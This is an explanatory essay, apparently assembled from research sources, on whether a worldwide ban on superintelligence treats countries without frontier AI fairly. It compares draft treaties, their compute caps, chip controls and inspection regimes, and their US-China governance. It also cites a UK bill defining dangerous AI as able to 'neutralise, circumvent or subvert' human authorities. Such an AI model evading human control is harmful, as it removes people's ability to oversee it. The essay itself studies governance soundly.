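# Is an equal ban on superintelligence fair to countries without frontier AI?

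## What would an equal ban forbid, and what does it mean to call it fair?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they want to do so within the coming decade. These companies now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, and most other countries have no company or laboratory that builds such models.

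Since late 2025, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked governments to ban superintelligence worldwide before anyone builds it. An equal ban is one that binds every state by the same rule. No country has superintelligence yet, so the ban would not take it away from anyone. But a few countries own most of the advanced chips, train the leading models and employ many of the researchers. A country with none of these might well question whether the ban treats it equally.

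### What the proposals would prohibit

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity.

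More than 800 public figures had signed the Statement at its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, and the count on the Future of Life Institute's page later passed 70,000. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the group as politically and geographically diverse. The evidence for political diversity is stronger than for geographic diversity, since nearly everyone named in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), comes from North America or Europe.

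The same release cites a poll of Americans, 64% of whom thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The respondents' nationality matters because public buy-in is one of the two conditions for lifting the ban, and the Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. If a favourable American poll counted as public buy-in, the ban could be lifted without anybody in Lagos or Dhaka having had a say.

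Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the proposal, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since it only asks for adequate safety measures first. Legislators have gone further. In September 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar proposed a prohibition that would be permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Both bills would also commit their governments to seek an international ban.

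The two bills set the bar in different places, which matters a good deal for fairness. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and AI that could easily be modified to do so. That bar is lower than the Statement's, and on a strict reading it might cover models that companies already sell. Such a ban would take away something the leading states already have. It would also shrink the stock of sub-threshold AI, meaning the models, chips and services that a ban would still allow, so other countries would have less to buy or copy. Under a high bar, the leading states would keep nearly everything they have, and other countries would still have the chance to use it.

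The British bill's definition is based on danger rather than ability. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers an AI system that can cause serious damage to the United Kingdom's security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the human authorities. If every country copied this wording and put in its own name, the ceiling would differ from country to country, because a system able to overwhelm the institutions of a small, poor state might fall far short of overwhelming Britain's. A treaty would need a common threshold to be equal.

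None of this is close to becoming law. More than 70 British lawmakers backed Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill is unlikely to pass Congress. In November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. His administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*), so an American announcement about "SI" is usually about ordinary AI.

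### One rule for all, or two classes of state

A treaty could also let some states do what it forbids to others. The standard example of such a tiered treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five could keep their weapons. Every other party promised never to acquire any and to allow inspections. In exchange, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear technology, calls on parties that have the technology to help others develop it, and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. An equal ban on superintelligence would bind the United States and China on the same terms as everyone else, with no cut-off date or list of exempt states.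 That removes the most obvious grievance against the NPT, but also the most obvious reason for a promise like the NPT's on peaceful technology, which helped compensate the other states for accepting the lower tier. Whether other states would still be owed such a promise under an equal ban depends on whether the chips and models that the leading states would keep amount to an upper tier.

### Equal treatment and fair treatment

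Imagine a coastal village where all the water comes from wells. Salt water lies below 100 metres, and one borehole that deep would spoil the supply for everybody, so the village forbids anyone to drill below 100 metres. Some families own drilling rigs and wells 90 metres deep, while others carry water home in buckets. The rule has formal equality, meaning that it applies to everyone. It also protects the families with buckets, because a neighbour's deep borehole would ruin their water too. But they can reasonably ask whether they can still drill to 90 metres, whether the rig owners will lend or sell, and who will measure the holes. These are questions of substantive fairness, which is about whether the village can justify the rule's actual effects on each household, given where each one starts.

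International law includes both ideas. The United Nations Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members, so in law Tuvalu is as much a state as China. The Charter also gives five members a veto in the Security Council, so states with equal legal status can still have very unequal power. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development, instead gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the global environment. All of them must protect it, but developed countries accept a heavier share because their societies have put more pressure on it and because they have more technology and money. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had already given developing countries more time to comply.

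The countries that build frontier models create most of the risk from AI and have most of the means to deal with it, which is a reason to apply the Rio principle to them. But that principle was a response to damage rich countries had already done, and superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone, so applying it to AI needs a separate argument. A pollution treaty can let a poor country pollute for another ten years, because a little more pollution does a little more harm. If a single superintelligence built anywhere could be a catastrophe everywhere, it would make no sense for a treaty to let a poor country spend another ten years trying to build one. Countries' duties would have to differ in other areas, such as who pays for inspections or who gets access to the AI that remains legal.

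### Which countries are without frontier AI?

States without frontier AI make up nearly the whole world, and they have less in common than the label suggests.

Some of these countries are middle powers with an AI industry, such as Canada, Germany, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. They have companies, universities and money, and their governments can at least imagine a national model near the frontier. All four signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before release and for work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance, all "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. This is oversight, well short of a ban, but it shows what such governments want from any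 rules about AI. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Other states matter because of what they supply. The *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, notes that most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company, on machines that come only from the Dutch firm ASML. A supplier can profit from the race to superintelligence without entering it, and could lose orders if the race stopped. It also has leverage that other countries lack, because a ban that works by controlling chips needs its cooperation. The United States already courts such states. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan and South Korea.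 China responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Low-income countries have no frontier laboratory to close and few chips to declare, and many would struggle to protect themselves from other people's AI. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. These figures are second-hand and don't measure the teams' quality, but the gap is so wide that even with a large error, low-income countries would still have far fewer teams.

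These groups overlap. South Korea makes chips and also has an AI industry, and Britain hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. Still, whether a ban is fair probably depends on the group. A middle power might have to give up its ambition to build superintelligence, and a supplier might lose part of its exports. A low-income country was never going to build superintelligence, but it might lose the cheap medicine or faster growth that someone else's would have brought it. In return, it would gain protection from a disaster it could not prevent by itself.

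### Three questions inside one complaint

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, argued that no country should be shut out of building, testing and using AI, and that each should be free to set its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She was talking about AI in general, not replying to a proposed ban, but her argument suggests three separate complaints a country could make against one: it takes away the option to build, it may leave some countries with plenty of AI to use and others with little, and others may set its terms.

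How much a state loses when a ban removes an option depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the ban with. The baseline could be today's world, a future in which companies race on and somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, or a future in which superintelligence is safe and its benefits spread. People who agree on every clause of the treaty can therefore still disagree about its fairness. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, holds that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every nation, though in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* he says he does not oppose AI in general, which he considers vital for science and the economy. Anyone who accepts his baseline will conclude that Malawi would lose nothing worth having under a ban, while someone who expects a safe superintelligence to make energy and medicine cheap will see a heavy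 loss, greatest where people are poorest.

How a ban divides its gains and burdens is a separate question. In an invented example, a poor state has 10 points without a ban and 11 with one, while a rich state has 100 without and 150 with. The poor state has lost nothing, so a complaint of harm fails, but it can still object that the rich state received 50 of the 51 points gained. Some people think this objection is decisive and others think it is envy, but either way it is not about the baseline. The Finnish text's words about the gap between countries concern this division, as does the Bridgetown participants' proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

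Fairness also depends on who decides. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned at the same summit that a small group of powerful actors must not monopolise the governance of AI. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* also reports his point that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems at all, which suggests that a vote alone might not give them much influence. A ban can apply equally to every country without giving each an equal say in how it is run. MIRI's draft, for example, would forbid superintelligence to all its signatories but leave changes to the agreement to a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Members of such a council would control the threshold and probably when the ban ends. Even a country that lost nothing by the ban and received a generous share of its benefits might have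 good reason to object if two other governments could lift it without consulting that country.

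## What would the leading states keep under a ban?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with two conditions, which is too little to show what a ban would leave in place. The fullest attempt to write a ban as law is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Its main rules seem not to have changed since its publication in November 2025. MIRI's May 2026 summary gives the same limits, and the abstract of the version republished in conference proceedings that July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same framework. The authors call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

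### The limits every party would accept

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train it by adjusting these numbers until it performs well, and they measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nobody can tell in advance how capable a run will make a model, so the draft limits computation. No party may carry out or permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run needs approval if it is between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone may do a smaller one without it. For models that existed before the agreement took effect, the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP per run.

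A limit on computation only works if inspectors know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government declares and inspectors can enter. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and gather them in declared facilities.

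The draft also restricts some research, because better methods can let developers get the same results with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Parties would have to stop or supervise work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. The technical body that administers the agreement could let a medical or self-driving project train above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

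These rules would hurt the leading states. Their companies could not train another frontier model, and foreign inspectors would work inside their largest data centres. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead but would keep much of the lead it has, so Scher and colleagues overstate the concession when they list among the agreement's costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

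### Models already above the limit

The cap applies to training, and a company can run a finished model for years without training it again. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. The owners of all these models could keep running them and selling access. Lawyers call this grandfathering, which means that those who already have something keep it after a rule stops others from acquiring it. The draft does this by applying the same rule to everyone but only to future training, without listing any favoured models or owners.

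The authors have a practical reason for this. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so anyone can download and run them, and no treaty could recall every copy. But that reason doesn't cover the closed models behind services such as ChatGPT, because their weights sit on servers that the company controls, and a government could order the company to delete them. For closed models, the authors argue instead that people already benefit from these services and that, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to bring superintelligence nearer.

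That judgement depends on when the treaty takes effect. A treaty that took effect in 2028 would grandfather whatever models companies had trained by then. According to Scher and colleagues, once a model can automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use such models as well as how they train new ones. So a late treaty might let the leading states keep stronger models, or it might have to take some away.

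The MIRI draft gives the leading states a reason to hurry, because its cut-off is the day the agreement takes effect, and whoever has the most chips can train the most models before then. The NPT's cut-off date had already passed when that treaty opened for signature, so no state could become a recognized nuclear-weapon state by testing a bomb during the ratifications.

The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 to show that treaties can set a limit below what states already have. Both went further than the MIRI draft, which sets its limit below existing models but doesn't require states to scrap any of them. The naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

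Other countries would also gain something from this leniency. Any party with enough chips could keep running and adapting open models such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly four and five times as much computation to train as the draft would allow for a new model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text (a word or part of a word). A team in Dar es Salaam could therefore train an open model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens of Swahili without anyone's approval, and on ten times as much with approval. That is a lot of text for a language with a modest presence online. Under the draft, though, no party would gain access to a closed model it did not train unless the owner agreed.

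### What a newcomer could build

Suppose a company in Nairobi buys 16 H100s and wants to build its own general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The company could add more chips, but then it would have to move them into a declared facility, and every run above 10²² FLOP would need approval. With approval and enough money, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP quickly, but it could not go beyond that.

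Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 500 times the legal limit. The 16 chips in Nairobi would need about a thousand years to do that much computation. An owner of 100,000 H100s would reach the legal limit in under three hours and Grok 4's total in about two months. The cap would apply to xAI just as it does to the newcomer, so xAI could not lawfully train Grok 4 again, but it wouldn't need to because it already has the model.

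The authors describe their limit as slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. That description is fair for DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the limit, but it is a poor guide to the gap between a newcomer and the largest models.

The company in Nairobi might hope to close this gap with more efficient methods instead of more chips. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, within six years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as Grok 4. The research restrictions are meant to stop this kind of progress, because it would also let somebody build a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list. A researcher in California would face the same restrictions as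 one in Nairobi, but the Californian's earlier discoveries would already be built into a grandfathered model. The Nairobi company could still build a useful model, and probably a good specialised one, but it would lose the chance to compete with the most capable models.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The draft would let the agreement's Executive Council cap the world's annual output of chips at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is meant to prevent a state from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and racing to superintelligence. AI chips typically last only a few years, so under a strict cap most new chips would replace old ones, most of which belong to a few countries.

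Suppose, for example, that the world has 1,000 AI chips, the leading states own 900 of them, and a fifth of all chips wear out each year. The Council allows factories to make 220 new ones a year. If every owner replaces what it loses, the leading states take 180, other states take 20, and 20 are left for expansion. Even if the other states received all 20 extra chips every year, they would need 40 years to reach 900, and the draft has no rule that reserves the extra chips for them.

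Chip sales between parties would at least have a presumption of approval. This is one of the draft's more useful provisions for a country with no chip industry, since it would end worries that a supplier's government might refuse a licence for political reasons, or at least give the buyer grounds to complain. But a presumption of approval doesn't oblige anyone to sell, or to sell at a price a poor country can afford. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, yet none of the fifteen articles requires a party to supply chips, models or money to another.

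There is no such presumption for the machines that make chips. Every transfer, even between two parties, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. The Council would assess the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or later withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that a factory can make chips for many years, and that a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. That danger is real, but countries that already have such factories could keep running them under supervision, while a country that wanted its first would need permission from both leading powers.

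The rule would also apply to suppliers. The Netherlands could not let ASML sell its chipmaking machines to another party to the agreement without permission from Washington and Beijing. Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, might not be a party. Under the proposal, it could follow the agreement as it follows the NPT, by declaring itself bound and accepting inspections without signing.

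A country that disliked these terms would lose a lot by staying out. Only parties could own or operate large clusters of AI chips. Sales of AI chips to outsiders would be refused by default, and outsiders would need authorisation even to buy other advanced chips, including those in many phones and laptops. Parties might also cut them off from renting chips over the internet or using AI models remotely. The authors regard supervised access to chips as an incentive to join. They are right, but that incentive also makes it hard to regard a poor country's signature as free consent.

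### Powers that belong to two states

So far the same words would apply to every party. Other articles of the draft mention the United States and China by name.

Every training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either could refuse. The company in Nairobi would have to submit all its training code and data for supervised review, and the technical body would share information about the run with the governments of the company's two strongest competitors. American and Chinese companies would face the same rule, but if a Chinese inspector blocked an American run without good reason, an American inspector could block a Chinese one in return. Kenya would have no inspectors, so it could not retaliate.

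Enforcement would also favor the United States and China. Any party could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, would have to approve it. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory, and probably a formal finding that they had broken the agreement. They could still watch each other, because the draft commits both to run independent verification with their own intelligence services and gives both everything the technical body learns. A state without spy satellites would mostly have to trust their word that they were complying.

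The draft also allows any party to take "protective actions" against a project to build superintelligence. These include sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate. On paper, Kenya would have the same right to take these actions as the United States.

Every party would also have the right to withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The United States would face the same requirement, though it is hard to see who would make it comply.

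Scher and colleagues defend the two-state Council by arguing that no halt could work without those two states, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Their text allows the Council to add members, and they expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats. MIRI's summary is less encouraging, since it says the Council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two. Other parties could recommend amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could also invite selected states to join its discussions, but they could not vote.

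In return, the Council's members would pay the whole regular budget. This would help low-income countries, though each would still have to pay for its own chip register and a domestic agency to supervise research. This arrangement also means that two governments would both fund the organisation and decide how it spends the money.

Some differences in treatment would not favour the leaders. Inspectors would choose their methods site by site, and the large data centres that once trained frontier models would probably face the strictest monitoring. But military and intelligence sites could get lighter monitoring, with less access for foreigners, and powerful countries have the most such sites. The authors admit that this might damage the agreement if other states saw it as unfair.

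### Other ways to write the ban

The limits do not technically require two-state control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same limits on training and chips but puts a much more ordinary international organisation in charge of them. It is a companion text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An older treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), uses the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP but differs sharply on existing models.

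| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models already above 10²⁴ FLOP | Stay in use; at most 10²³ FLOP per run of further training | Same | Nobody may possess or use them |
| Approval of smaller runs | American and Chinese inspectors, above 10²² FLOP | An international agency, above 10²² FLOP | National regulation, above 10²¹ FLOP |
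| Changes to the treaty or its limits | The US and China amend the treaty | Any party can block an amendment | All parties review the limits yearly; a future agency would adjust them |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All parties pay, on a scale based on the UN's | No rule |
| Sharing of benefits | No duty | Voluntary contributions to help states build capacity | Duty to cooperate in good faith on distributing benefits |

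The companion text would give ten of the Council's fifteen seats to states elected by region and the other five to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions would need a simple majority. A proposed training run could go ahead if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. The company in Nairobi would no longer need two rival governments to agree. The text also has no provision for a cap on chip production, so growth elsewhere would not have to wait for replacements in the leading states. But the newcomer would still face the 10²⁴ limit while existing models were grandfathered, and the ban on research would be broader, covering even work that makes AI cheaper to use.

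Miotti's treaty comes closest to equality in what states may hold. It would forbid the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of models above the limit, so the companies that trained the strongest ones would have to switch them off. That would remove the grandfathered advantage, but everyone would lose access to those models, including OpenAI's customers and the Swahili team, which uses an open one. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using open models, and such a ban would mostly bind those who obey the law. The leading states would keep their chips, since the treaty obliges them to report large concentrations of advanced hardware but doesn't cap the total. The treaty would take effect once two states had ratified it, and neither would need to have frontier AI.

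ControlAI, which Miotti heads, later published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties of this kind might fail, describes the plan's first phase as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would license AI development under compute thresholds, so the company in Nairobi would deal with a Kenyan authority before any foreign one, if Kenya had the experts to staff it. A 20-year term would also help other countries plan, whereas the MIRI draft would last indefinitely, and its authors think the halt might take decades. But 20 years is still a long time to remain behind a competitor that kept its chips and researchers.

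A more drastic way to deal with the leaders' advantage is to take frontier development away from individual countries. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one international body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and having it distribute the benefits equitably among its member states. American and Chinese companies would lose the right to work at the frontier, like everyone else. But this would no longer be a ban on building advanced AI, and its fairness would depend heavily on who ran the body.

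At the permissive end, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends oversight of development above a compute threshold, under which companies that satisfied the overseers could continue. A treaty that consisted only of the *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow even more. xAI could keep Grok 4 and train something a hundred times larger, as long as the result fell short of superintelligence. The company in Nairobi would also be freer, with no cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and no foreign inspectors, but it could train only what it could afford. Scher and colleagues reject a limit that high because nobody can predict which training run would cross it.

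## Would a ban freeze the gap between countries?

Countries would enter a ban with large gaps in how good their best AI models are, how many AI chips they have, how much their people use AI, and how rich they are. A ban could narrow one of these gaps while another grew, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Who has what

The world's AI computing capacity, or compute, equals that of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of this capacity is in the United States. Using customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else.

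According to an older estimate by Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of large chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound because it includes only clusters that researchers could verify. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. But these errors mostly concern China, and correcting them would not add many chips to the estimates for Africa or South America.

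The country where AI chips are located can also differ from the home country of the company that owns them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are outside the United States. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found 33 countries with AI chips that customers can rent through a public cloud service. Only 24 had chips suited to training models. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Of the 132 sites on the researchers' list, 26 were in the United States, but American companies operated 87, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The list leaves out private clusters and counts a small site the same as a large one.

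Even some rich countries have little computing power for AI. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot study of six large cloud providers, which found AI chips for rent in only 17 of the 38 OECD countries.

Counting data centres is less informative, because the count doesn't show how many AI chips they contain. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a directory that lists more than 4,400 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and some 260 in all of Africa. That count puts Germany ahead of China, which is plainly wrong for AI.

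For models, the lead is smaller, but fewer countries share it. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and by 14 at most. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models.

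China and the United States also have the most top AI researchers, according to a ranking by The Economist that MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces. The ranking draws on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and counts people where they work, so a Nigerian who moves to California adds to the American total. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures that Cai and Guan cite. These figures leave out state money, so the ratio for total investment is probably smaller than 23 to 1.

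AI use has spread much further than AI chips have. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries close to one in twenty do.

### Stopping the leaders and stopping the followers

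Two cars are driving along a road at 60 kilometres an hour, one kilometre apart. If a barrier stops the first car, the second catches up in a minute. If the police stop both cars at the same moment, they stay a kilometre apart.

If a ban covered only superintelligence, the leading companies would sooner or later reach the limit, while others could keep approaching it. The others would also need less computation than the leaders did, because methods improve. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Grok 4, released only six months earlier, scored slightly lower and took an estimated 86 times as much computation to train. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation, so OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 with about 11 times Kimi's computation. Epoch labels its estimates for both American models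 speculative, but even a fivefold reduction in computation would greatly increase the number of organisations that could afford to catch up.

Chinese companies would probably catch up first, followed by companies in middle powers with their own chips and engineers. For a country like Malawi, a ceiling on American models would at first narrow the gap between the best model it could download and the best model anywhere.

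The MIRI draft would come closer to freezing the gap. It would limit training to about a sixth of the compute used for Kimi K2.5, and its restrictions on research would block the better methods that let followers get more from less compute. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, said in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space". *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, quotes the speech as a sign of American hostility to regulation. Vance's point applies to any treaty that stops training and research everywhere on the same day, although he was defending an industry whose incumbents are mostly American and wasn't discussing a ban on superintelligence.

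Limits on chips could stop followers in another way, because several of them plan to buy far more chips than they have. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a data centre the Indian company Reliance is planning at Jamnagar would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty let the Stanford total of 17.1 million grow by 5% a year, the whole world could add only 855,000 in the first year. Filling the Jamnagar site would therefore take more than a year, even if India got every additional chip. A site planned in South Korea would use more than five years of the world's growth.

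The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration adopted in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, is a partial precedent. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy from American suppliers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the rule would badly hurt countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia that had staked their AI plans on getting more chips, and warned that it might strengthen China as an alternative supplier. The rule was one country's export control, not a ban on superintelligence, so it shows little beyond how chip limits affect buyers. But a ban run jointly by the US and China could be harder on these buyers, because a country that Washington refused could no longer turn to Beijing.

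### An illustration with 100 units of compute

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 elsewhere, which roughly matches the shares Epoch reported for May 2025. A treaty lets the total grow by 5% a year, and owners replace chips as they wear out. After *n* years the total is 100 × 1.05ⁿ, regardless of how it is divided among countries.

If the treaty shares out growth in proportion to what each country already has, every holding grows by 5% a year and the shares never change. If all the growth goes to states other than the United States and China, those states hold 10 + 100 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) units after n years. They have 73 units after ten years and 81 after eleven, so they pass the United States in year 11. If growth is shared by population, other states get almost four-fifths of it, because the United States has about 4% of the world's people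 and China about 17%. They then pass the United States in year 13.

| Who gets the growth | United States, year 11 | China, year 11 | Elsewhere, year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country, in proportion to its holdings | 128 | 26 | 17 |
| Each country, in proportion to its population | 78 | 27 | 66 |
| Only states other than the US and China | 75 | 15 | 81 |

The ban and the cap are the same in all three rows, so whether the gap in computing capacity stays or disappears depends on the allocation rule. Under proportional growth, the gap even widens in absolute terms, with the American lead over the states elsewhere rising from 65 units to 111.

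The right to replace old chips matters more than the right to add to the total. If a fifth of all chips wear out each year, 20 of the 25 units that factories make in the first year are replacements. A treaty that sent all newly made chips, including replacements, to other countries would put them ahead of the United States in the second year. No American government would sign it, but one can imagine a less extreme version in which the leading states replace nine of every ten chips they lose. A negotiator for a poorer country would do well to ask about replacement before arguing over growth.

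Even if the states elsewhere overtook the United States in total compute, they would also still have far less per person, because they have about 6.5 billion people and the United States has about 350 million. In year 11 of the most generous rule, an American would have about 17 times as much compute as a person elsewhere, down from about 140 times at the start. The compute elsewhere would belong to many owners. Without a further rule, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates might take most of the growth because they can pay for it, or Microsoft might put its own chips in Malaysia and count them towards Malaysia's share.

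### What would happen without a ban?

Countries' shares of the world's compute might not change much even without a ban. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will own around 15%, Europe around 5%, and other countries outside the United States around 11%. That would leave the United States with 69%. The forecast takes account of large projects in countries such as the UAE, India and Brazil, some of which may never get built.

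China's share could also be lower. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Chinese companies can also import chips, legally or otherwise, so the share they own could still rise as forecast. But if domestic production is that low, the forecast depends heavily on American export policy.

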